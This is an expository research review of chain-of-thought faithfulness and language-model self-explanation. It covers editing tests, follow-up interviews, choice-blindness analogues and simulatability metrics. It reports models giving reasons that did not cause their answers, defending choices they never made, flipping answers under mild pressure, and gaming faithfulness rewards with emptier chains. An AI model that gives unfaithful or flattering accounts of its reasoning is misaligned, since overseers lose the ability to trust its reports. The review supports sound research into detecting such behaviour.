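An experimenter can discourage people from tidying up their thoughts by telling them not to explain themselves and having them practise on a few sums. A model learned to write mostly from text that people produced for readers, and further training rewards some kinds of output over others. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested how well a model can imitate unpolished thinking. They used recordings of ten university students who made 630 remarks in total while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, a student's previous remark and asked it to produce the next one as a novice would.

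The model's remarks were much longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what came before. When one student said only "Two atoms", the model responded by laying out a solution to the whole problem. Giving it more context, such as the problem statement and the tutor's feedback, made its remarks slightly more similar to the students' but even more coherent. The model also overestimated how well the students would do. They got the next step right about 36% of the time, but the model's average estimate was 69% with little context and 83% with more. A smaller open model, WizardLM-2-7B, showed the same tendencies.

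Borchers and colleagues suggest that models write this way because they learned from polished solutions and have no working-memory limits to break up their speech. Their prompts were deliberately minimal, so better instructions might produce more convincing simulated students. The experiment also tested imitation, not the text a model writes for its own use. But it shows that models can easily write a coherent, step-by-step account of solving a problem, so we shouldn't take coherence as a sign that the account records any actual process.

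### Four ways to edit the text

We can edit a model's chain of thought and see what it then answers, which would be difficult to do with a person's thoughts. Lanham and colleagues introduced four such tests. Suppose a model solves 68 + 57 by writing "8 + 7 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1. 6 + 5 + 1 = 12. The answer is 125." The table shows each edit applied to this chain.

| Edit | What the model now reads | If the answer changes | If the answer is still 125 |
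|---|---|---|---|
| Truncate | Only "8 + 7 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1", then a request for the answer | The missing text affected the answer | The model can finish the sum without writing the rest |
| Insert a mistake | "8 + 7 = 14, so write 4 and carry 1", after which the model writes the rest itself | The model relied on the written digits, especially if it answers 124 | The model ignored the mistake, or noticed and corrected it |
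| Paraphrase | "Eight plus seven makes fifteen", and so on | The exact wording mattered, or the paraphrase lost something | The model did not need the exact wording |
| Filler | A row of dots as long as the chain | The content mattered, or the dots confused the model | The model did not need the content, though it may have used the extra tokens for hidden computation |

To decide between the two explanations for a correct answer after filler, we also need to know how the model does with no text between the question and its answer. If it adds correctly with dots but not without them, the extra tokens help even though they are meaningless to us.

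None of these outcomes directly shows whether the chain is faithful. Truncation and inserted mistakes test for what Lanham and colleagues call post-hoc reasoning, meaning text that a model writes after it has settled on a conclusion. Such text can still be accurate. A model could add the columns internally, carry the 1, and then write down exactly those steps, in which case cutting the text would not change the answer. A model that answers 124 after reading the altered digits is using the text, but the text may still leave out why the model chose to add. For these reasons, Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof that a chain is faithful.

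### What the edits have found

In the 2023 results, removing all or part of the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Replacing the chain with dots never improved accuracy over having no text, so this model didn't seem to rely on hidden computation. Paraphrasing the chain made little difference, so the model didn't seem to rely on codes in its wording either. The result with dots may not hold for every model, since *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) cites work by Pfau and colleagues in which filler tokens did serve as computation steps.

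A changed answer can be hard to interpret, as one of Lanham and colleagues' examples with an added mistake shows. In a fictional population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues note that the model often picks the closest option in such cases, but it didn't quite do that here, because 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. The altered text certainly affected the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model chose 4.67%.

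Garcia found a more general problem with tests that corrupt a finished chain. He used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and school arithmetic problems whose solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of these solutions, by swapping operations and changing numbers, lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B by 76 points. When he removed only the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, from 96% to 92%. The model had mostly been copying the answer from the last line, so the large drop did not show that it needed the last few steps of reasoning.

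Garcia then gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line. Models with 7 billion parameters got almost nothing right because they followed that line. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed it in 30% of cases, and the largest model, Qwen 2.5 32B, in about 1%, so the problem may be small for today's leading models, which he did not test. When he checked the smaller models while they were writing, they had committed to an answer early in less than 5% of cases, so the results do not mean that they had settled on an answer before reasoning.

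Lanham and colleagues' test with inserted mistakes avoids part of this problem because the model writes the rest of the chain after the mistake. If its answer line changes, the earlier text must have caused the change. But the model can also correct the mistake as it continues. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses bracket matching, logic and arithmetic, corrupts one step and deletes everything after it. This removes the answer line and any later correction, but also correct steps that the model might have needed, so a different answer could come from the missing text instead of the corrupted step.

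*CRoS* (2026) raises the same objection to truncation and reports the effects of training models to do well on these tests. If a model is rewarded whenever cutting its chain changes its answer, it can earn the reward by writing a less useful chain, because its answer is then closer to a guess and any cut is likely to change it. The trained models did write shorter, less informative chains, which often didn't derive the answer at all. Rewarding models for being affected by inserted mistakes made them explore and correct themselves less. A model that spots the wrong digit in 68 + 57 would lose points on such a test, although it has read the text more closely than one that carries on to 124.

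### Steps that a model needs and steps that it doesn't

A chain of thought has to contain part of the model's working when a task requires a longer sequence of operations than the model's layers allow. A model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do one after another before producing the next token. Later tokens can draw on earlier activations, but a result in the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it down as a token. Garcia cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that writing steps lets models of the usual design solve a wider range of problems. He adds that the proof doesn't show whether a given model uses its steps in this way.

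To find out whether a task is of this kind for a given model, we can compare its accuracy with the chain to its accuracy when it sees only the question. Garcia proposes this as a requirement for any test that corrupts chains:

accuracy with the chain − accuracy with the question alone > ε

where ε is a minimum gap that the researcher chooses and confirms with a statistical test. If the gap is smaller, a model that shrugs off a corrupted chain may simply be answering from the question. To get a set of suitable problems, Garcia wrote some with distracting details and kept 60 that the model solved less than half the time from the question alone. The answer did not appear at the end of these chains. Corrupting the first third, which picks out the relevant quantities, lowered accuracy by 77 points.

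The older results from Lanham and colleagues allow a similar comparison. They cut or altered chains, plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original chain was left, and measured the area above the curve. This area is 0 if the edits never change the answer, and larger the more often they do.

| Test | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Effect of truncating | Effect of mistakes |
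|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

With five options, guessing gets 20% on AQuA, so the model could do little without a chain of thought, and its answers depended heavily on the chain. It could answer the easy science questions without one, and changing the chain usually didn't change those answers. On LogiQA, the chain hardly improved the score but often affected the answer, which is possible if it fixed some answers and spoiled about as many others. A model may therefore rely on text that it doesn't need, and we can't tell from an average score which questions it would have got right anyway.

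*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found a similar split within chains. Across 56 combinations of model and test, it cut chains at late steps that seemed to be padding. These steps were mostly padding on tasks with simple answers, which the model had settled early, but on tasks with a lot of computation the cuts removed real work. The effect was clearest in models with 12 to 14 billion parameters and almost absent in smaller and larger ones, so it would be rash to assume it holds for much larger models.

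Whether a step is necessary also depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues found that edits affected larger models less on most tasks, and affected models less on easier addition problems. They describe this as less faithful reasoning, but the larger models may have been able to do more without writing. Wang and colleagues measured whether direct answers and chains of thought depend on the same internal concepts, and found the larger models within a family more faithful overall. These results are compatible, because a strong model could ignore its text after solving the problem internally in the same way the text describes.

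If a model can't reach its answer without writing a chain of thought, some information has to pass through the text. But the model could in principle encode that information in its choice of words rather than their meaning, which is why the paraphrasing test matters. A model that needs to write out its arithmetic also may not need to write why it chose that calculation. It may have recognised a familiar type of problem, or followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it.

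Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, try to measure how much a chain leaves out in this way. For each step Aᵢ, they identify S, the earlier steps from which it logically follows, and R, the remaining earlier text. The undisclosed part of the dependence is

I(Aᵢ ; R | question, S)

which is the information that R still gives about the step once we know the question and S. In the sum 68 + 57, the step "6 + 5 + 1 = 12" needs only the question and the carried 1. If the model became less likely to write it because of an unrelated remark earlier in the chain, the written logic would not explain the change. Adding up these amounts for all the steps and the answer, then dividing by the total influence of earlier text, gives the share that the logic leaves unexplained. On mathematics and multi-step questions, this kind of unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related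 to whether the answer was right, so researchers can't find unfaithful chains by looking for wrong answers.

On rule-based tasks, then, a chain of thought is the strongest evidence of a model's reasons when the rule takes many steps to carry out and the model fails without writing them. Most interpretation tasks don't meet these conditions. A model can reach a verdict on the guide dog without writing anything first, so any reasoning it does write can leave out what mattered, such as the rule's purpose.

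## What does a follow-up interview add?

If a model gives its verdict on the guide dog in a single word, there is no chain of thought to read, but a researcher can still ask it afterwards what it took the rule to mean, how sure it is, or what would have changed its verdict. Psychologists have interviewed people in this way for a century and have learned a lot about how such interviews go wrong.

### Interviewing people

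The psychologist Jean Piaget began his career giving children standard reasoning tests and became more interested in their wrong answers than in their scores. In the 1920s, he developed the clinical interview, in which the experimenter chooses each question based on the child's last reply. In *The Child's Conception of the World* (1926), he warned that replies vary in value. A child may say anything to get the interview over with, invent a story she doesn't believe, or repeat what the question suggested. She may also work out an answer on the spot, or express something she already believed.

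Piaget and his colleagues used counter-suggestions to tell a conviction from a guess. In one task, the experimenter pours water from a wide glass into a narrow one and asks whether the amount is still the same. If the child says yes, the experimenter might reply that another child thought there was more, because the water is higher. A child who was guessing may well switch, while one who is convinced is more likely to defend her answer, perhaps by saying that the water could be poured back.

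Survey researchers use a related method, cognitive interviewing, to find out whether people understand a question as its author meant it. The interviewer follows an answer with probes such as "How did you come up with your answer?" or "What does this word mean to you?" In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (Adhikari, Weber and colleagues, 2025), one language model interviewed others that were playing members of the public. Another model read the transcripts and flagged problems with the questions. For instance, it flagged the statement that the US Congress acts in citizens' best interests as too general. The ratings alone would not have shown why that statement was hard to answer.

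### Explaining choices that nobody made

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their own behaviour. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts their experiment with four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position. They talked about differences between the stockings instead.

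Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own actions using common theories about why anyone would act that way. Quality is a more familiar reason for choosing stockings than their being on the right. They also found that outsiders who only read about a situation often guessed the same reasons as the people who had been in it. A reason based on a common theory can still be true, but an outsider could have given it too.

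Ericsson and Simon objected to questions like "why did you choose this pair?" because people may never have paid attention to the cause of their choice. People might have answered more accurately if asked which pair they looked at last.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Wu reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and confidently gave detailed reasons for choices they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

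Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who chose the better of two AI-written responses. They caught 9% of 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a response that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" by reference to the planet Venus. The justification page showed the other response, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But some people who raised no objection wrote justifications that matched their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, so a failure to object doesn't always mean the person was fooled.

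Choice blindness shows that people can give a fluent, detailed reason that could not have caused their choice, so fluency and detail are poor evidence that a reason is true. It doesn't show that people's reasons are usually false.

### What a model can consult when asked "why?"

A model explains an answer by continuing the transcript, so people sometimes conclude that it has no memory of its reasoning and can only guess at it from the text, as a stranger would.

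That is too strong, because of a mechanism called attention. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token i, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. A later token t has a query qₜ, and it receives a weighted sum of the values so far:

Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ, where wₜᵢ is proportional to exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists, the weights add up to 1, and i runs over the tokens up to t. A value is often a list of over a hundred numbers, and it can carry intermediate results that never appeared in the text. In the models discussed here, later text doesn't change the keys and values of earlier tokens. The software usually stores them, but it can also recompute them from the same text. So when the model writes an explanation, it can draw on what it computed while reading about Derek and reaching a verdict.

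This access is limited. If the model settles on a verdict in a late layer, few layers remain for putting the reason into words, because results it hasn't written out can't pass back to earlier layers. It can still build up the explanation over several tokens, but it has to find the relevant results among everything else it has computed. Training may also have given it little incentive to look for them, since whoever rewards it may not be able to tell an accurate justification from a convincing one.

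Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, showed that a model can have access to a trace of earlier processing without using it. They altered the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first part of a conversation, then asked it whether anyone had done so. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%, barely higher than without the alteration, but it rose to 39.9% when the prompt explained how such a trace could persist.

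A model can also lose access to its earlier reasoning if the software deletes the chain of thought from the transcript before the follow-up question. Wu removed reasoning models' chains of thought in this way, so the models could not look back at them when explaining their choices.

### Reports of decisions that didn't exist

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives an example in which there was no earlier decision to report. He showed two open models ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly, and had them reply only "DONE". When he later asked for their choice, the answers were spread across all ten options. For each model, the text before that question was the same in every run, and so were the activations. Either model may have favoured some options, but nothing in its state could have made option 7 the secret choice in one run and option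 3 in another.

When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned about 99.9% probability to option 8, so they could report a choice that was in the conversation. They also justified whichever option had been sampled and recorded in the transcript, and when the prompt had given a reason for the choice in advance, they gave that reason. But they could read that reason in the transcript, so this doesn't show that they can report a reason nobody wrote down.

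The same argument applies to a close verdict. Suppose that after reading about Derek, a model gives "yes, he broke the rule" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. A researcher runs ten copies, and six answer yes. Asked why, those six mention the sign's wording, while the other four mention its purpose. Each copy may be naming something that did affect the probabilities, but that doesn't explain why one copy answered yes and another no, because they differed only by a random draw. An accurate report would be that the two considerations conflicted and the decision was close. A researcher who interviews only one copy would probably hear about only one of the considerations, so it helps to repeat the original question before asking about the answer.

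### Moving the question, or changing the answer

A researcher can adapt Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders to measure how much an explanation depends on access to earlier processing. The researcher asks for the reason in the original conversation, then gives a different model the same vignette and verdict and asks why somebody might have answered that way. Suppose models whose verdicts depended on the wording mention it 90% of the time, and the outsider mentions it 85% of the time. If the outsider's rate approximates how often a model would mention the wording without having relied on it, a mention multiplies the odds that the wording was decisive by 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. If the outsider mentioned the wording only 10% of the time, a mention would multiply the odds by nine.

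A fresh conversation with the same model is a less clean comparison. The new copy may process the vignette much as the original did, so it isn't really an outsider. It can still help show how much the visible answer influences the explanation. If the researcher leaves out the verdict and asks what matters in the case, the model can't simply defend what it has already said.

The researcher can also ask about an answer the model never gave, which is like swapping the photographs. Wu did this with 15 models. Each model chose the better response in each of 200 pairs and explained its choice. The next message falsely congratulated the model on preferring the other response and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%.

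DeepSeek-V3 was hardly ever fooled in a pilot, but in one reply it justified a choice it had not made. It had preferred Response B for steering the discussion towards a solution and had described Response A as repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it cited A's focus as a strength and a confusing tangent in B as a weakness.

Wu suspected that the models caught the mistake by comparing the interviewer's statement to their written reasoning. In another version, the first reply contained only the label of the chosen response. Acceptance of the mistake rose significantly in four of the 15 models, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six still caught nearly every mistake. So written reasoning helped some models, but others caught the mistake without it. The label was still in the transcript, so DeepSeek-R1 could have noticed the contradiction.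 It may have believed the interviewer, or simply answered the question it was asked.

In these tests the interviewer misdescribed an answer that was still in the transcript. A researcher can instead change the transcript by adding a reply the model never gave. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with out-of-place words. When asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model by default called it an accident. But it tended to say it had meant the word if the researchers had also inserted the matching concept into its earlier activations. This suggests that the model's answer depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text.

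### Leading questions and agreeable answers

Counter-suggestions are difficult to use with language models because the models change their answers so easily. In Wu's third condition, the interviewer correctly stated which response the model had chosen, said that the other was much better, and suggested that the model reconsider. Among the 13 models that Wu tested properly in this condition, the median model switched in 91.4% of cases. Some of these models had almost always corrected a false statement about their choice, so they switched even though they could tell what they had chosen.

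By Piaget's standard, nearly all of these choices would be guesses. But many of the pairs were close, and people disagreed about them too, so reconsidering could be reasonable. A stricter test would use questions with a definite answer, such as 68 + 57. To test a verdict on the guide dog, the researcher could make a second copy of the conversation and offer a terrible argument, such as that Derek didn't break the rule because it was a Tuesday. If the model changes its verdict as readily for that argument as for one about the sign's purpose, it is probably deferring to the interviewer.

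Resistance can also be misleading. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model was less willing to change its mind when it could see its earlier answer, but only if the researchers presented the answer as its own. When they attributed the answer to another model, it changed its mind about as often with the answer visible (33.2% of cases) as with it hidden (31.3%). A model that defends its verdict in an interview may therefore do so because the verdict is its own rather than because it had strong grounds for it. Presenting the verdict as someone else's would help distinguish these reasons.

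Even wording that isn't meant to persuade can change what a model reports about itself. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models a data-entry task in which the software rejected every submission with a new error message. With every action, the models had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool that supposedly reset their "processing state" to a neutral baseline but had no effect on the task. Szeider tested for semantic invariance, meaning that a faithful report should stay the same if only the wording around it changes.

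After the models used the tool, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A tool with a neutral description had less effect on every model. The soothing description produced the full drop even when the tool's response was neutral. In two of the four models, the effect persisted when Szeider told them that such language was cosmetic and to rate only their progress on the task.

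The task remained impossible throughout, so the ratings were a poor measure of progress. They may still have been faithful. Szeider held the task fixed but not the models' activations, and he acknowledges that the description could have changed some internal state that the models then reported correctly. He also asked the models about strain rather than the reasons behind their answers.

A researcher can test stated reasons more strictly by copying a conversation up to the model's verdict and asking for the reason in different words in each copy. One copy might get "What decided it for you?" and another "How did the owner's aim affect your answer?" Everything the model computed up to the verdict is the same in both copies, so if the stated reasons differ more between the two questions than between repeated runs of the same question, the wording must be responsible.

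Telling a model that it was wrong also gives it a strong hint about what to say next. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) analysed 603 sessions in which models judged who had written a text, learned the truth, and then explained their reasoning. The paper highlights DeepSeek V4, which mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, yet had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence in a blind version of the task. It concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a report of how the model reached its judgement. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because a model that relied on stereotypes would be correct to say so. But anyone who learned that the guess was wrong could have offered the same explanation.

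### Cross-examining an explanation

*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) automates a search for contradictions through follow-up questions, much as a lawyer asks a witness about the details of her story. Given a multiple-choice question, a model's answer and its explanation, the system breaks the question and explanation into short subject-verb-object statements and looks for those that connect to one of the answer options. A language model turns these into yes-or-no questions, and the system records the reply expected from a consistent model. If the model being tested replies differently, the system counts an inconsistency.

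In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner is donating items for auction, a Sikh guest is handing out flyers, and the question is who is giving. The explanation describes the Jewish guest as giving items and the Sikh guest as giving information, yet the chosen answer is the Sikh guest. One follow-up question is whether donating items implies giving them, and the system's expected reply is yes, in line with the explanation. Another is whether donating items is giving, and the expected reply is no, in line with the chosen answer. No sensible pair of replies can match both expected replies, because the explanation already conflicts with the answer. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect that kind of conflict directly.

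The researchers tested the method on 20 questions from BBQ, a dataset designed to reveal social bias. An older model, Flan-UL2, had already answered the questions and explained its answers. Three people rated each follow-up. Full marks required a coherent yes-or-no question that could expose a contradiction, along with the correct expected reply. The best version of the system attempted two follow-ups per explanation. At least two raters gave full marks to 45.0% of these attempts, while 30.0% produced no usable question and reply. A language model writing three follow-ups on its own got full marks for 38.3% and failed on 6.7%.

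Leaving out failures, which are easy to detect automatically, about 64% of the system's follow-ups were good, compared with 41% for the language model alone. But the language model produced more good follow-ups in total, with 23 from 60 attempts against the system's 18 from 40. With so few explanations, the comparison could easily come out differently on another set.

The ratings also measured the quality of the questions, not how many contradictions the questions exposed or whether those contradictions revealed anything about how Flan-UL2 chose its answers. Villa and colleagues say that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness. A contradiction shows that the explanation and the follow-up reply can't both be right. Agreement shows less, especially within the same conversation, where the model can read its earlier explanation and match it.

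### An interview about the guide dog

Suppose a model has read about the "No Dogs Permitted" sign and answered that Derek broke the rule. The table gives some questions a researcher might ask, with invented replies.

| Question | Possible reply | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| What does the sign forbid, in your own words? | Bringing a pet dog into the restaurant | How the model describes the rule now; a guide dog isn't a pet, so this description conflicts with its verdict |
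| What did you take "broke the rule" to mean? | Going against the sign, whether or not he deserves blame | The model may have answered a narrower question than the researcher had in mind |
| How did you come up with your answer? | The sign says no dogs, and Derek brought one | A hypothesis that the wording decided the verdict |
| You also considered why the owner put up the sign, didn't you? | Yes, I took that into account | Very little, because the question supplies the reply |
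| Another reader thought Derek didn't break the rule, since his dog disturbed nobody. What do you think? | He still broke it, but the owner should make an exception | The verdict survives one good objection |
| What would you say about Bill and his monkey? | He didn't break it, because a monkey isn't a dog | A prediction to test in a new conversation |

The order matters because each question stays in the transcript. Once the researcher has mentioned the owner's reasons, the model can bring them up in every later reply, so the open questions should come first. Piaget couldn't undo the effect of an earlier question on a child, but a researcher can ask a model each question in a separate copy of the conversation. Another copy could reverse the leading question: "You ignored why the owner put up the sign, didn't you?" If the model agrees with both versions, neither reply is evidence of the reasons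 behind its answer.

An interview is most useful for finding out how a model understood the task. The reply about blame suggests that the model separates breaking a rule from deserving criticism for it. Someone who compared only the ratings might conclude that models and people weigh wording and purpose differently, when in fact they understood the question differently. After the interview, the researcher could reword the question and see whether the verdict changes. Interviews can also suggest new explanations, which can be worth testing even if the model made them up.

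Follow-up interviews are bad at confirming a model's explanations. A model that weighed both the wording and the purpose of the rule could say that Derek broke it because he brought a dog. If a model repeats that reason under further questioning, it could be because the reason is true or because it is already in the transcript. The reply about Bill is more useful because it contains a claim about a case the model hasn't yet judged. If a fresh copy of the model says that Bill did break the rule, the wording wasn't the whole reason, however consistent the model's answers were in the interview.

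## How can a stated reason be checked against the model's behaviour?

Asking a fresh copy of the model about Bill's monkey checks its explanation of Derek's case against one new input. The basic behavioural measure of faithfulness repeats this check on many inputs:

agreement = (inputs on which the stated rule predicts the model's answer) / (inputs tested)

The measure does not depend on whether the answers are correct. A model that states the wrong rule and follows it every time has an agreement of 100%.

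### Choosing inputs that separate the rules

Suppose a model has labelled the five strings correctly and gives its rule as "contains a digit". A researcher then asks it to label 100 new strings. For 80 of them, the rule "the last item is a digit" would give the same label, because the string either ends in a digit or has none. The other 20 have a digit only before the last item, as in "rope 3 cloud bird sugar". If the model's labels match its stated rule on all 80 and on 10 of the 20, agreement is 90%.

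That figure is weak evidence for the stated rule, because only the 20 strings on which the rules differ can favour it over its rival, and tossing a coin would also match about 10 of them. A model that used the rival rule throughout would reach 80%. The researcher should therefore report agreement on those 20 strings separately or, better, test more strings of that kind.

Randomness makes the score harder to interpret. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs. Suppose a second model does follow "contains a digit" but slips at random on one string in ten. Its agreement is also about 90%, but it would have about two mismatches among the 20 separating strings and eight among the rest, whereas the first model had all ten among the 20. Running each string several times would also show how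 often a model gives different answers to the same string.

### Predicting answers from an explanation

Most explanations are less exact than "contains a digit", so readers have to work out what they imply. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measured how well people can do this, a property called counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation was accurate about the model, even though it was false about birds. GPT-4, in contrast, gave a sensible explanation that didn't match its next answer. It said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then said that pork belly is not hard to find there.

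For each explanation, language models wrote several related questions. People judged what answer the explanation implied for each one, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it implied nothing. They then calculated two scores from the remaining questions:

precision = share of the questions on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between two of the questions

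An explanation about all meat is more general than one about only pork, because it has implications for a wider variety of questions. General explanations were neither more nor less precise than narrow ones.

On yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had precision between 77% and 84%. When the researchers made a model defend the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure detects bad explanations. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise than those written after it. Precision barely correlated with how convincing people found an explanation (0.012). Two people's ratings of the same explanation correlated at 0.388, so disagreement between raters can't account for the lower figure. The low correlation supports the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations.

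A precision of 80% may still owe little to the explanation. Someone who knows only that GPT-4 thinks a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca might guess what it will say about pork belly. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had other models predict each answer twice, with and without the explanation. Their score is the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

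If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they provide 6 of the 20 percentage points still available, so the NSG is 30%. A negative NSG means the explanations mislead.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one dataset, the model decides whether each of two patients, who differ in at most two features, has heart disease. Every tested model's explanations helped the five predictor models predict its answers, with an average NSG between 11% and 36.5%, so at best they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Randomness limits the maximum score. For Qwen3 32B, a perfect predictor would have reached 77.8% and the explanations reached 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only about a third of the shortfall from 100%.

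The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, much like Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. Models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage held even for the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce a chain of thought by default and so had none to consult. But explanations from the unrelated models provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the explanations' predictive value therefore doesn't depend on introspection, though they may still be true, since models with similar training may decide for similar reasons.

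In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Swerving contradicts the principle it gave, while both answers fit a rule it never stated, "spare the women". Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar. Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas like this one, with an average NSG of 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

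### Asking for a change that would flip the answer

These tests need a person or another model to interpret the explanation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) avoids this by asking for explanations that can be tested on the model itself. In one example, Llama 2 reads a résumé and says that the candidate is not a good fit for a software job. The researcher asks it to change no more than five words so that the answer would be yes, and it replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. The researcher then shows the edited résumé to the model in a new session, and the explanation passes if the model says yes. The session must be new because in the old one the model could say yes just because the researcher had asked for a résumé that would get that answer.

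The researchers tested two other kinds of explanation in the same way. The model either listed the words it needed for its answer or blacked them out itself, and it passed if it could no longer answer without them.

Results for these older open models varied with the task, the model and the kind of explanation. The largest Llama 2 model reliably produced edits that reversed its verdict on film reviews, but not on the other three tasks. Its lists of necessary words passed the check on two of those three tasks but not on film reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference.

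For a particular explanation, a failed check is often stronger evidence than a passed one. If the edited résumé still gets a no, the model was wrong about what would change its answer. But any competent writer can turn a bad review into a good one, so a model can pass without knowing anything about how it classifies reviews. It could also pass the third test by blacking out the whole text, although Madsen and colleagues didn't see this happen. They consider a failed check less informative than a passed one, because a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. That is right if the question is whether a model can ever explain itself.

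### Mentioning what made a difference

Another approach is to change the input first and then see whether the explanation mentions the change. Atanasova and colleagues (2023) inserted a random adjective or adverb into a sentence, and counted an explanation as unfaithful if the word changed the model's answer but did not appear in the explanation. The corresponding score is

P(explanation mentions the word | the word changed the answer)

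A model can get a perfect score by repeating the entire input in every explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, fix this by also counting mentions of words that made no difference. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 insertions, with these results:

| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 60 | 40 |
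| Answer did not change | 180 | 720 |

The original score is 60%. The new score is the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between the two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (60 × 720 − 40 × 180) / √(100 × 900 × 240 × 760) ≈ 0.28

A model that mentions nine words in ten regardless of their effect would score 90% on the original measure but 0 on this one.

Siegel and colleagues applied it to 62 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and larger models scored higher. They also compared models trained to follow instructions with models that imitated human explanations. Neither group was clearly more faithful, and many of the differences were due to the length of the explanations. Longer explanations mentioned more words, both relevant and irrelevant.

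The measure can misjudge explanations when an answer has more than one sufficient reason. Joe's unruly dog violates both the wording and the purpose of the restaurant's rule. If a model treats either violation as enough, removing only one won't change its verdict on Joe, and an accurate explanation that mentions the removed violation will count as a false alarm.

Siegel and colleagues also warn that a high score may not come from self-knowledge. If a problem has one natural solution, a competent model will use it, and a model trained to write humanlike explanations will describe it. They suggest testing models on tasks with several plausible ways to reach an answer. The labelled strings are such a task, because an explanation that mentions digits must still specify whether their position matters.

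### Hints that models follow without saying so

Hint experiments change the input in a way that no respectable explanation would cite. The researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it:

faithfulness rate = (switched answers that acknowledge the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hinted option)

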